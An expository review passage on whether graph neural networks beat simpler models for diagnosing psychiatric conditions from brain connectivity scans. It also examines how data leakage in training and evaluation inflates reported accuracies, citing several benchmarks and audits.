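Han and colleagues tested whether message passing helps at all by comparing eight graph models with MLPs, a convolutional network for connectivity matrices and a range of classical methods on four datasets. Only ABIDE involves a psychiatric diagnosis. The models predicted sex in the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort (PNC), and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in the Human Connectome Project (HCP) and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD).

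Each of ten runs used a random 70% of the people for training, 10% for choosing settings and the remaining 20% for testing. For ABIDE, that means about 100 people for choosing settings and 200 for testing. Logistic regression and MLPs did better than most of the graph models on ABIDE and PNC. They did about as well as the two best graph models, NeuroGraph and the Brain Network Transformer, which uses attention to exchange information between brain regions. The best baseline on ABIDE had an AUC of 0.737.

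Han and colleagues tuned the models only roughly equally. The options they list make 48 combinations for a GCN, 72 for a GIN and 63 for logistic regression, but only 16 for BrainGNN and 24 each for NeuroGraph and the Brain Network Transformer. A defender of those last three models could fairly ask for a wider search. Han and colleagues also don't name the test behind their p-values, so readers can't tell whether it accounted for the overlap between the ten splits.

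Their experiment on edges is more convincing because it compares each GNN with itself as they vary the share of strongest edges kept, down to none. Without edges, a GNN still transforms each region's connection profile, but regions can't exchange information, so it should lose any benefit of message passing. But the GCN, GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE (a GNN that typically averages the neighbours' features) got worse with more edges on all four datasets. BrainGNN and the BrainGB design also did best with few edges.

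The performance of NeuroGraph and the Brain Network Transformer stayed fairly stable across densities. Both have residual connections, which carry the original connectivity values past the message-passing layers to later layers. When Han and colleagues removed these connections, the two models declined like the others. Much of the success of the benchmark's best graph models therefore seems to come from bypassing message passing.

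Lara Rangel and Heinbaugh, in *On the Limits of Applying Graph Transformers for Brain Connectome Classification*, ran a similar test on the NeuroGraph datasets of healthy adults. They removed edges at random to imitate noisy data, and found that both ordinary GNNs and graph transformers kept their accuracy even with every edge removed. The edges did no harm in this test, but a network that does just as well without them gives no reason to think that the graph was helping.

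### How message passing can blur the regions

Han and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with each region's connection profile, which contains the region's correlation with every other region. Each node therefore has information about the whole brain before any message passing. The profiles also overlap heavily, because regions that work together have similar correlations with the rest of the brain.

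They measured this overlap with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a matrix. The usual definition scales the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and then computes

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when one pattern accounts for everything, to the full number of regions, when all patterns are equally strong. The toy brain with regions A, B and C has an effective rank of about 2.4 out of 3. The average is 26 out of 200 (13%) in ABIDE, 7% in PNC, 9% in ABCD and 38% in HCP.

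Message passing then averages profiles that are already alike. In the toy brain, A has the profile (1, 0.6, 0.1) and C has (0.1, 0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, is 0.38. Suppose each region again gives half the weight to itself and half to its neighbours, with no learned weights. A and C both have B as their only neighbour, so after one round A becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) and C becomes (0.35, 0.75, 0.75). Their similarity rises to 0.85, and after a second round it is 0.96. If patients differ from controls in how A and C relate to the rest of the brain, much less of that difference reaches the last layer.

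Researchers call this over-smoothing. Han and colleagues looked for it by measuring the average similarity between regions in the last layer of a GCN, a GAT and the Brain Network Transformer without its residual connections. Denser graphs generally made the regions more similar, and higher similarity went with poorer predictions in all three models and all four datasets.

That correlation doesn't prove that smoothing caused the decline. Adding edges also brings in weaker correlations, which are more likely to be noise, so the networks might have done worse because they used information from the wrong neighbours. El Gazzar and colleagues favour this explanation. Replacing the strongest edges with random ones, while keeping the number of edges fixed, could separate the two explanations. The decline in HCP is also somewhat puzzling, since its profiles overlap far less than those in the other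 datasets.

Han and colleagues used their explanation to design a hybrid model. One part is linear and receives the plain list of correlations. The other is a GAT in which each node carries a summary of one region's signal over time. These summaries overlap less between regions than connection profiles do. A final layer combines the two parts. Because the linear part tends to dominate, they trained the GAT alone for the first 10 to 50 passes through the data.

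| Dataset | People | Task | Best baseline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | 1,009 | Autism | AUC 0.737 | AUC 0.732 |
| PNC | 504 | Sex | AUC 0.827 | AUC 0.834 |
| HCP | 982 | Fluid intelligence | Correlation 0.270 | Correlation 0.247 |
| ABCD | 7,327 | Fluid intelligence | Correlation 0.348 | Correlation 0.358 |

Every difference in the table is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs. The comparison slightly disadvantages the hybrid, because it is measured against the best baseline on each dataset. But the hybrid was tuned over a grid of 108 combinations of settings, more than any graph model it was compared with. So even with better-suited node features, adding a GNN to a linear model made little difference to accuracy.

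### Newer comparisons

*A comprehensive benchmark of graph neural networks* (Mhanna, Achard and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful statistics of the comparisons. It covers 1,513 people from four datasets, including ABIDE and a collection on ADHD. It used repeated nested cross-validation, which chooses each model's settings using a second split inside the training data, so the people in the test set have no influence on those settings. It compared models using a corrected test of the kind Nadeau and Bengio proposed, with a further adjustment for the large number of model pairs.

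On ABIDE and the ADHD data, no model family was significantly better than another. The simpler models also needed much less computing. Besides GNNs and classical models, the benchmark included graph kernels, which measure how similar two graphs are. A classifier such as a support vector machine then uses these similarities. A kernel that compares the shortest paths between regions was 98% accurate on the COMA dataset, so the graph can be useful without a neural network.

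A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two models perform equally well. In the earlier example of the corrected test, with 100 differences and a standard deviation of five points, a gain had to be about 3.4 points or more to be significant. This kind of test would probably miss a GNN's two-point advantage on ABIDE. But Mhanna and colleagues released their folds, settings and individual predictions, so others can count how often two models disagree.

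Mhanna and colleagues connect their results to the fixed order of the regions. In a brain atlas, region 17 is the same region in everybody, so each entry in a list of correlations refers to the same connection in every person, and logistic regression can learn one weight for each connection. Molecules have no shared numbering of atoms, so a GNN is useful for them because its output doesn't depend on how the atoms are numbered.

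*Neurodiversity Meets Colors* (Dantas, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) points out that GNNs have the same problem, because a network that ignores the order of its nodes also ignores where each region is and what it does. Connection profiles restore some of this information, since their entries come in a fixed order, but averaging all regions at the end mixes the regions together again. This may be why BrainGB got better results by concatenating the regions instead.

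Two further comparisons on ABIDE differ on which alternative to graph models is best. Donghi, Pasa and colleagues (2026), in *On the application of neural networks for structured domains to fMRI data*, found that graph models and graph-time hybrids could not match models that use only the signals over time, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a signal one time point after another. Ding, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, tested 13 deep learning models on 1,025 people from ABIDE. Their LSTM was 57.7% accurate, below their MLP at 58.8%, GCN at 62.9% and 1D CNN at 67.4%.

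The GCN's four-point lead over the MLP in Ding's study is only limited evidence for message passing. The MLP in El Gazzar's benchmark reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6% on a different ABIDE sample, and Ding and colleagues included no support vector machine or logistic regression. Some of their other networks seem to have trained badly. One specialised GNN was 53.6% accurate with an F1 score of about 40%, which suggests that in some runs it put nearly everyone in the same class. The GCN's results varied by 6.7 points from run to run. A benchmark that covers many models can still leave some of them poorly tuned, and the LSTM did well in one study and poorly in another of the same disorder, so a single study is not enough to rank architectures.

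The most accurate model in Ding's study was SPDNet, at 68.2%, less than one percentage point ahead of the 1D CNN. SPDNet treats a connectivity matrix as a single point on a curved surface, which respects the mathematical constraints on such matrices, and it doesn't pass messages between neighbours as GNNs do. Dadi and colleagues had already got better results from similar geometry, using their tangent-space measure with only logistic regression. These findings give some support to designing models around brain connectivity, but not to GNNs specifically.

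### Do tailored networks do better?

Defenders of GNNs can reply that most of these benchmarks test standard architectures, which other fields developed for other kinds of graph. Chan and colleagues accept that plain GNNs don't clearly beat support vector machines or convolutional networks, but say that more carefully designed ones do improve accuracy. For example, *BrainIB*, a GNN that searches for a small set of edges sufficient to predict the diagnosis, was more accurate than all ten competing methods on three psychiatric datasets in its developers' tests.

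In those tests, the team that designed the winning model also ran the competing models, a weakness that equal-tuning benchmarks are meant to fix. Han and colleagues tested four models designed for brain networks, and two of them beat most standard GNNs. Tailoring a model to brain networks therefore probably improves on a plain GCN, but the same two models only matched a tuned logistic regression.

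Four designs are a small part of the field, however, and Han and colleagues left out several recent ones, including networks that learn their own graph. A bigger gap is that all the graph models in their benchmark and in El Gazzar's use only brain graphs. Chan and colleagues found that studies combining brain graphs with population graphs tended to report the highest accuracies. The two studies they cite to show gains from careful design also use population graphs, one of them together with brain graphs. The two benchmarks therefore can't rule out that population graphs help.

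Chan and colleagues warn that combined models have more adjustable parameters than brain-graph models, and that a brain-graph model of the same size might perform as well. They add that many studies neither control nor report model size, and they call for new benchmarks that include the latest designs and hold size constant. If a population graph includes personal data such as age and scanning site, a fair baseline needs the same data. A team can supply it to logistic regression by adding a few columns to the list of correlations.

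The problem might instead be the graphs. *Defining and Benchmarking a Data-Centric Design Space* (2025) reports that better choices in preparing the data consistently raised accuracy on ABIDE and HCP compared with standard pipelines. The options included keeping only the moments of strong activity, using other measures of correlation, and adding the relation between one region's signal and another's a moment later. This supports the complaint that benchmarks use default graphs. But most of these changes alter the numbers that describe the brain, which a support vector machine could use too. A study would have to give both models the improved data before crediting the GNN with the higher accuracy.

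The newest argument is about scale. *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph model that learns general patterns from over 25,000 people in 27 datasets before being adapted to a particular disorder. The UK Biobank results give some reason for hope, since the adaptive GNN improved with more data. The 400,000 graphs in the training collection overstate its size, because they come from about 60,000 scans that the team divided into regions using eight atlases. A useful test would compare the finished model on new people with a tuned linear model and with a non-graph network trained on the same 25,000, to see whether any improvement came from the graph or the extra data.

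### Were the benchmark's graphs too dense?

Chan and colleagues also criticise El Gazzar's graphs, which they describe as fairly dense (keeping 50–90% of the connections) and binarised (with every remaining edge set to 1). If Chan and colleagues are right, the GNNs in that benchmark were at a disadvantage.

It is unclear whether the graphs were dense. El Gazzar and colleagues define the threshold as the percentage of strongest connections they select, which fits Chan's description. They later report testing a GCN at thresholds from 50% to 95% and getting better results at 70–85%, which they take as a sign that thresholded graphs are noisy. That conclusion makes more sense if the threshold is the percentage of connections they removed, so that the best graphs kept only 15–30%. Chan's summary, in which all three earlier benchmarks favoured dropping at least half of the connections, also fits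 only this second reading, because on the first reading no graph in the test dropped more than half.

The density of El Gazzar's graphs matters less now that GNNs have done worse than other models on sparse graphs. Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges by default in their standard GNNs, which still did worse than logistic regression. Ding and colleagues kept the top 10%, and their GCN was 4.5 points less accurate than their 1D CNN.

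Chan and colleagues noticed that many of the less accurate studies binarised edges, while the best ones usually kept the edge strengths. This only hints that binarising lowers accuracy, because the studies differ in many other ways. Chan and colleagues single out NeuroGraph's own design as the best in the NeuroGraph benchmark, and its published code also binarises edges. The code keeps the top 5% of positive correlations by default and sets every remaining edge to 1.

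In the threshold test, the GCN's accuracy depended strongly on the threshold, and the best value differed between disorders and between types of GNN. This is a problem for GNN research in general, because a team that tunes the threshold for its new network but leaves its baseline GCN at a conventional 50% gives the new network an advantage.

El Gazzar and colleagues suggest graph diffusion as a partial remedy. It replaces the original graph with

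$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\theta_kT^k$$

where $T$ spreads information from each region to its neighbours, $T^k$ repeats this $k$ times, and the weights $\theta_k$ set how much each number of steps counts. In the toy brain, A and C would gain a weak link through B. The team stopped at two steps. Diffusion made the GCN less sensitive to the threshold at the lower values and sometimes more accurate. They tried it only on the GCN, and they don't claim that it lifts GNNs above the other models.

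### Using GNNs for explanation

Despite their own results, El Gazzar and colleagues argue that GNNs that only match other models in accuracy can still be useful to a team that wants to learn which connections differ in a disorder. Gallo and colleagues' depression study is a good test of this argument. They trained GCNs separately on 2,338 people from REST-meta-MDD and 1,039 from PsyMRI, a collection of 23 cohorts from around the world. They then used GCN-Explainer, which looks for the small part of the graph that best preserves the network's predictions.

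Four connections, including the one between the left and right thalamus, ranked among the ten most influential in both datasets. Two random lists of ten connections would rarely share even one. The thalamus also mattered in a second test, where hiding its connection profile from the trained network lowered balanced accuracy by 6.3 points in PsyMRI and 4.6 in REST-meta-MDD.

This is much better agreement than Chan and colleagues found across the literature, and it came from a network that was only about 61% accurate. But three of the four shared connections link a region to its counterpart in the other half of the brain. Such pairs have some of the strongest correlations in almost everyone, so the method may partly favour strong connections, whether or not they are related to depression. Running the method on networks trained with shuffled diagnoses would show how many of the four still appear.

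Simple models can offer explanations too. Logistic regression has one weight per connection, and Gallo's study needed ordinary t-tests to establish that the thalamic connections were stronger in patients. Han and colleagues argue that the two kinds of model complement each other. In their hybrid, trained to predict fluid intelligence, the GAT concentrated on tight groups of regions, while the linear part spread its weights across the brain. This difference is real, but part of it may come from how each model works. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which two explanation methods picked out different features from the same network.

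For depression and autism, nobody knows the right answer to check an explanation against, so Ding and colleagues also examined scans of people doing tasks, such as moving or listening to language, that activate fairly well-known brain regions. The GCN found most of the movement regions but fewer of the language regions, and the regions the various models picked out were more scattered than the known patterns. The GCN was about 85–88% accurate at recognising the tasks, far better than any model in these benchmarks was at identifying autism or depression.

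## What happens when test information leaks into training

Equal tuning makes a comparison between models fairer, but all of the accuracies can still be too high if information about the test people reaches the models during training. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts such leaks into eight types. In some, the team never fully separates the training data from the test data. In others, the model receives a feature it shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. In the rest, the test people are related to the training people or differ from the people the paper makes claims about. Leaks can occur in at least five ways that matter for GNN studies of psychiatric diagnosis.

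### Choosing connections before the split

A 116-region atlas yields 6,670 connections, so many teams keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. If a team compares the groups using everyone's data before splitting it into training and test sets, it has used the test subjects' diagnoses to choose the model's inputs.

Leakage can greatly inflate accuracy even when the scans contain no information about diagnosis. Suppose a study has 50 patients, 50 controls and 6,670 connections that are pure, independent noise. By chance, the ten connections with the largest group differences will each differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the team selects these ten using all 100 people, a classifier that combines them will get roughly 85% of people right, even under cross-validation, because the test people's scans were used to choose the connections. Accuracy stays near 50% if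 the team instead selects ten connections using only the training data in each fold. Connections in real scans are correlated, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

How much leaked feature selection inflates accuracy depends on how strict the selection is. Racz and Csukly (2026) tested this on three public EEG datasets in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*. When they used the full dataset to pick the best half of about 400 features, the effect was negligible. In a second analysis, with a different classifier and one set of features per person, they kept only the top ten, and the leak raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an audit of Parkinson's disease research, attributes the inflation from feature selection in gene-expression data to the use of the labels.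 Dropping brain connections without using the diagnosis, for example because they barely vary between people, should therefore inflate accuracy much less.

Parisot and colleagues (2018), in *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks*, used the correct order on the popular 871-person ABIDE subset, separating the training and test data before selecting connections. They started with 6,105 connections, trained a simple linear classifier on the training set only, dropped the connections with the smallest weights, and repeated this until the chosen number remained.

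### Keeping the checkpoint that does best on the test fold

A network's weights change with every pass through the training data, so its accuracy on new people rises and falls. Teams save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and have to decide which one to test. Han and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes, kept the checkpoint that scored best on the validation set, and ran it on the test set. Test information leaks into this choice when a team instead measures every checkpoint on the test set and reports the highest accuracy.

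Suppose a network has learned nothing, and its 100 checkpoints vary as much as ten independent sets of guesses would. The best of ten sets would score, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With 29 test people, as in a fifth of COBRE, the reported accuracy of the best checkpoint would be about 64% instead of 50%. With 174 people, a fifth of the 871-person ABIDE subset, it would be about 56%. Averaging over five folds doesn't remove the gain, because each fold's accuracy comes from its own best checkpoint.

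Graph researchers outside neuroscience have made this mistake too. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Graphs* (2022) checked how four well-known GNNs had been evaluated. Only one paper clearly reported accuracy on a test set. Two were ambiguous, and the GIN paper reported the average accuracy on the same folds used to choose the model. GIN is one of the three types of GNN that recur in the psychiatric literature, so some teams that adopted it may have copied its evaluation method too.

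### Putting one person on both sides

Many fMRI studies cut each scan into short windows to follow changes in connectivity or to get more training examples. A scan of 180 images, for example, yields six windows of 30. If a team splits these windows at random into five folds, all but about one in 3,000 test windows will have at least one other window from the same person in the training data. The network can then learn to recognise individuals and recall their diagnoses, which does not help it diagnose new patients.

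Racz and Csukly measured the effect on recordings from people with schizophrenia and controls. They cut the recordings into windows of five or ten seconds and trained three kinds of model, including a foundation model pretrained on a huge collection of recordings. Each cell shows the accuracy when windows were split at random, then the accuracy when all of a person's windows were kept on the same side of the split.

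| Dataset | People | Convolutional network | Decision trees | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 85.3% → 81.3% | 95.4% → 82.3% | 96.4% → 83.5% |
| RepOD | 28 | 86.3% → 58.1% | 97.5% → 64.7% | 98.3% → 73.1% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 80.5% → 67.7% | 94.4% → 64.9% | 88.8% → 59.4% |

With a random split, RepOD looked like the easiest dataset for all three models, although it has only 28 people. Its recordings are the longest, at 12 minutes, so the models had many examples of each person to memorise. The newest model was as vulnerable to this leakage as the older ones.

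Structural scans have the same problem when a team treats each two-dimensional slice of a brain as a separate example. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when all of a person's slices were kept together in either the training set or the test set. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* lists published Alzheimer's models with this flaw, including four with accuracies of 95% to 98% on samples of 36 to 200 people.

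Oversampling can have the same effect even with only one scan per person. Suppose a study has 50 patients and 122 controls and balances the groups by adding 72 copies of patients' scans. If the data are then split into five folds, each copy has a four in five chance of landing in a different fold from its original. SMOTE's blended cases match the originals less exactly, but they still carry information across the split. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan count oversampling before the split as a leak.

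### When a population graph may include the test people

Most population graphs include the people in the test set as nodes during training. The network uses their scans, and their features influence those of their neighbours, but it doesn't use their diagnoses. Machine learning researchers call this a transductive setting. In an inductive setting, the network must classify people who were absent during training.

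The transductive setting is legitimate if a team wants to classify a fixed group whose scans it already has, such as the undiagnosed members of a research cohort. The paper must say so, and the diagnoses of the test people must stay out of the features, the edges and the choice of checkpoint. The result is misleading if the paper presents it as the accuracy for new patients at a clinic. Those patients aren't in the graph, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes adding someone to a graph built around a fixed cohort as awkward. The model in *GKD* (2021) doesn't need the graph to classify new people. In that paper's tests on ABIDE, two earlier population-graph models lost about 10% of their performance when the graph was unavailable at test time.

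Edges can also reveal the diagnosis. ABIDE records some personal data only for autistic participants. If a graph links people with similar entries in one of these fields, a blank entry identifies someone as a control. *GKD* dropped these fields before building its graph.

One partial solution is to build separate graphs for training and testing. *HDGL* (2023) describes a version of its model that learns only from graphs of people in the training set, then builds new graphs of people in the test set. This keeps the test scans out of training, but each person's prediction still depends on who else is in the test graph. A clinic that scans one patient at a time would have to decide whom to link that patient to.

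Access to the test scans during training doesn't necessarily make a population graph more accurate than simpler models. In *Are Population Graphs Really as Powerful as Believed?*, Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2024) trained all their graph models transductively and tuned them over at least 200 runs. They also gave their baselines every feature that the graphs used, including those used to build the edges. On the 871 people from ABIDE, a random forest was 70.5% accurate and a ridge classifier 70.1%. Their figure for the population GCN, 69.5%, was the one its developers had published, so it doesn't come from the same test. The developers' own baseline had scored only 66.8%, and better tuning of the baseline was enough to close that gap. El Gazzar's and Han's benchmarks tested only brain graphs, so this is some of the best evidence that population graphs have no clear advantage either.

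### Opening the leaks on purpose

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment on leakage in connectivity research, reported in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They introduced leakage deliberately and ran over 400 pipelines on four datasets of children, adolescents and young adults, each with about 400 to 8,000 people. Their main model was ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small. It predicted age, matrix reasoning (a visual puzzle test) and attention problems, using the 5% of connections most closely related to each. They measured success by the correlation $r$ between predicted and true scores, over 100 repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

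The table shows the results for the smallest dataset, a sample of up to 605 young people from the Human Connectome Project Development study. The first row gives $r$ without leakage, and the other rows give the change from that value.

| Pipeline | Age | Matrix reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Connections chosen using everyone | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
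| 20% of people duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives on both sides | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Site correction fitted to everyone | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Covariates removed using everyone | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

Leaky selection of connections raised $r$ for predicting attention problems from a useless 0.01 to 0.48. A diagnostic model with $r$ = 0.48 would be about 71% accurate, by the same conversion that equated Flint's 61% accuracy with a correlation of 0.27. That is close to the average accuracy for depression in Chan's review, although almost all of the 0.48 correlation came from the leak.

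Leakage hardly affected age predictions, because the scans contain a strong signal for age. The signal for psychiatric diagnosis is much weaker. The best models in the equal-tuning benchmarks reached only about 70% accuracy for autism and 63% for depression, so leakage could raise these scores substantially.

The last row of the table shows that leakage can also make a model look worse than it is. Covariate regression removes the part of each connection that variables such as age or head motion can account for. Doing this on the training and test participants together lowered the scores in nearly every case.

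Leaky selection affected the largest dataset least, probably because with thousands of people it picks much the same connections whether or not the test people are included. The effect of every leak also varied more in small samples. When the team drew samples of 100 children, putting relatives in both the training and test sets changed $r$ for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With 400 children, the range was −0.12 to +0.13.

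Leakage also changed which connections looked important. The weights of the model with leaky selection correlated at only 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the clean model. So a paper with this leak could report the wrong biomarkers as well as the wrong accuracy.

None of this directly measures how much leakage inflates a GNN's diagnostic accuracy. Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted continuous traits with linear models, and they didn't test leaks through the choice of settings or checkpoints. They expect leakage to affect neural networks more, since these can memorise data. A later autism experiment by Ubaida and colleagues, whose audit is described next, supports this. They trained a graph attention network on half of the 871 people from ABIDE, and its accuracy was 30.5 points higher on that half than on the other. Its outputs also identified who had been in the training set (AUC 0.710) better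 than they identified autism in new people (0.610). If some people in the test set had duplicates in the training data, a network like this would probably classify most of them correctly.

### An autism pipeline with 99.9% accuracy

In October 2026, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, published an audit of a pipeline for recognising autism that had a reported balanced accuracy of 99.9%. They reran its released code, got the same figure, and found five leaks by reading the code:

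- Two of the pipeline's three "sites" were questionnaire datasets in which the label is a simple function of the answers.
- The pipeline kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out scanning site.
- It combined the predictions of several models with weights fitted to the same people it then scored.
- In its privacy analysis, it used probabilities drawn at random around the true label instead of the outputs of a model.
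- It fitted the site correction to all sites, including the held-out one.

They then closed the leaks in steps.

| Step | Balanced accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline as published | 99.9% | |
| Remove the questionnaires | 63.7% | −36.2 |
| Use real model outputs and stop choosing checkpoints on the test site | 55.7% | −8.0 |
| Refit the combining weights without the test site, and report a different system | 64.6% | +8.9 |
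| Fit the site correction inside each fold | 63.2% | −1.3 |

Almost the whole fall came from the questionnaires, which don't involve brain scans. One dataset has ten answers for each of 1,054 toddlers and labels a toddler positive when the answers add up to four or more. The other has ten answers for each of 704 adults, with a cut-off of seven. These rules reproduce every published label. A model trained on the answers only has to learn to add them up and apply the cut-off, so near-perfect accuracy is unimpressive. Kapoor and Narayanan would class the answers as illegitimate features, but Ubaida and colleagues call this a flaw in the task design rather than leakage in the classical sense.

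The audit is therefore weak evidence about how far leakage inflates accuracies based on scans alone. The second step is more relevant. It lowered the pipeline's score by eight points, to near chance, but it closed two leaks at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the choice of checkpoint. Ubaida and colleagues do report that without this choice, the original network put almost everyone in the same class.

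In the third step, Ubaida and colleagues stopped reporting the graph network and switched to their best system, a support vector machine combined with a model of non-imaging data such as age and IQ. The increase at that step therefore doesn't show that closing a leak improved the model. A separate test gives a better estimate of how much the leaky weights raised performance. With the same two models, the AUC was 0.697 when the weights were fitted to everyone and 0.682 when they were fitted without the test site. The final 63.2% also comes from the combined system, while the graph attention network alone ended at 59.8%.

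Ubaida and colleagues describe the pipeline they audited as typical of the literature, but readers can't check this because they neither name nor cite it. Few of the GNN studies in Chan's review report accuracies anywhere near 99.9%, and a pipeline that mixes scans, questionnaires and a privacy analysis is unusual. The audit shows how several ordinary-looking mistakes can combine, but a single case can't establish how often this happens.

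### The graph networks after the repairs

After removing the leaks, Ubaida and colleagues compared several models on the 871 people using leave-one-site-out testing, in which a model trains on 16 sites and is tested on the 17th. For the attention network, they chose among four configurations using four of the training sites, decided when to stop training using another part of the training data, and used the held-out site only once. All the computation in the study, including the privacy experiments, took about an hour on a single graphics processor, so limited computing power is not a good reason to skip these precautions.

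| Model | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | 0.648 | 59.8% |
| BrainGNN-style network | 0.675 | 62.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.679 | 63.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.667 | 61.2% |
| Random forest | 0.628 | 57.7% |
| Non-imaging data only | 0.615 | 60.0% |
| Support vector machine plus non-imaging data | 0.682 | 63.2% |

The non-imaging model used age, sex, three IQ scores, handedness, head motion and whether the person's eyes were open. Its AUC was only about three points below that of the attention network, which had all the connectivity data.

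The evidence that the support vector machine beat the attention network is mixed. The support vector machine alone was right about 157 people, and the attention network alone was right about 113. McNemar's test gives

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|157-113|-1)^2}{157+113}=\frac{1849}{270}\approx 6.85,$$

well above the 3.84 needed for significance (p = 0.009). The support vector machine also had the higher AUC at 13 of the 17 sites. But the difference in overall AUC, 0.031, had a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.065, so it was not significant (p = 0.063).

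The two tests can disagree because McNemar's test depends on the cut-off and the AUC doesn't. At a cut-off of 0.5, the attention network classified most participants as autistic. It correctly identified 77% of the autistic participants but only 42.5% of the controls. Its lower accuracy may therefore be partly due to a badly placed cut-off, which a team could change. The BrainGNN-style network, which learns which regions to keep, was statistically indistinguishable from either of the other models. The results are consistent with the equal-tuning benchmarks, in which GNNs had no visible advantage, but they don't show that GNNs are worse in general.

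Ubaida and colleagues also trained on 14 sites and tested once on the other three, New York University (NYU), the University of Michigan (UM) and the University of Utah (USM), which had 359 people in total. The support vector machine reached an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.679 in the leave-one-site-out test, and the attention network reached 0.706, compared with 0.648. The researchers conclude that performance held up on an external cohort.

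This compares different people. The 0.679 covers all 17 sites, and the three held-back sites were already among the easier ones. In the leave-one-site-out test, the support vector machine had AUCs of 0.754 at NYU, 0.716 at UM and 0.797 at USM. Weighted by the number of people, that is

(172 × 0.754 + 120 × 0.716 + 67 × 0.797) / 359 ≈ 0.749.

The same calculation gives 0.725 for the attention network. On the same people, both models therefore scored about one to two points lower when all three sites were held back, rather than six points higher. A drop this small is unsurprising, because an average of site AUCs isn't quite the same as one AUC for all 359 people, and the models had fewer people to learn from. It is fair to say that performance held up, but the higher figures are not evidence that the models do better on new sites.

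The choice of sites is also odd. Ubaida and colleagues call them the three largest, but USM, one of the three, has 67 people in the sample, while the University of California, Los Angeles, which was not chosen, has 85. Los Angeles was one of the four sites where the attention network beat the support vector machine. The three held-back sites had also appeared in the leave-one-site-out results and belong to the same ABIDE release, so this was not a test on an independent cohort, as the paper acknowledges.

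### Two answers on site correction

Rosenblatt and colleagues found that fitting the site correction to all participants, including those in the test set, changed $r$ by at most 0.01. Ubaida and colleagues found that using the held-out site's own scans to fit its correction raised the AUC by 0.031 for a random forest and 0.024 for the combined system. The support vector machine's gain of 0.020 was not quite significant, and the attention network did not improve. Gains of 0.02 to 0.03 are as large as those many papers report for a new architecture.

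The studies disagree less than it seems, because they made different comparisons. Rosenblatt and colleagues split people at random, so the training data usually included others from the same sites as the test people. A clean pipeline could estimate each site's correction from the training data and apply it to the test people. Ubaida and colleagues held out whole sites, so their clean pipeline had no training data from the new site to estimate a correction and left those scans uncorrected. They were therefore comparing a correction with no correction, and they accept that the difference is an upper limit on the leak's effect.

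The data also differ, since Rosenblatt's datasets came from studies with well-coordinated scanning, while the ABIDE laboratories scanned people independently. Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that site correction that leaks test information would probably matter a lot if one site had scanned the patients and another the controls, which is nearly the case for autism in SRPBS.

In their audit, Ubaida and colleagues write that correcting all the sites together had harmed the attention network, and that its AUC rose from 0.578 to 0.648 when they refitted the correction inside each fold. But in their direct comparison on identical folds, the network's AUC was 0.646 with the test site's scans included in the correction and 0.648 without them, so something else must account for most of the earlier rise.

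Using a new site's unlabelled scans is legitimate under much the same conditions as using a transductive population graph. A hospital could scan a batch of people, estimate the correction, and then classify them, but it couldn't do this for its first patient. Ubaida and colleagues recommend reporting the result without this practice and giving the gain from it separately, though they don't call it invalid.

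Site correction is harder to defend when it uses the diagnosis. Some methods take the diagnosis as an input so that they can remove differences between sites without removing differences between patients and controls. If a team fits such a method to everyone, the diagnoses of people in the test set help determine their corrected scans. Madani and colleagues name diagnosis-aware site correction as one reason to treat their ABIDE results, including the 95.0% ensemble, as exploratory.

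### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers, all describing leakage, that had found errors in 294 studies across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, covering 648 affected studies in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common such errors are, because researchers tend to look for errors where they expect them, so counts within one literature are more informative.

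| Literature | Studies checked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric prediction | 100 | 53 had no separate test data or processed training and test data together | Princeton University |
| Neuroimaging | 122 | 18 had related training and test data | Princeton University |
| Prediction from brain scans | 57 | 10 may have reduced the data using everyone | Rosenblatt and colleagues |
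| Schizophrenia from EEG | 95 | 61 split windows at random, chose features on everyone, or both | Racz and Csukly |
| Alzheimer's disease, deep learning | 44 | 2 met all three criteria for rigour | *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* |

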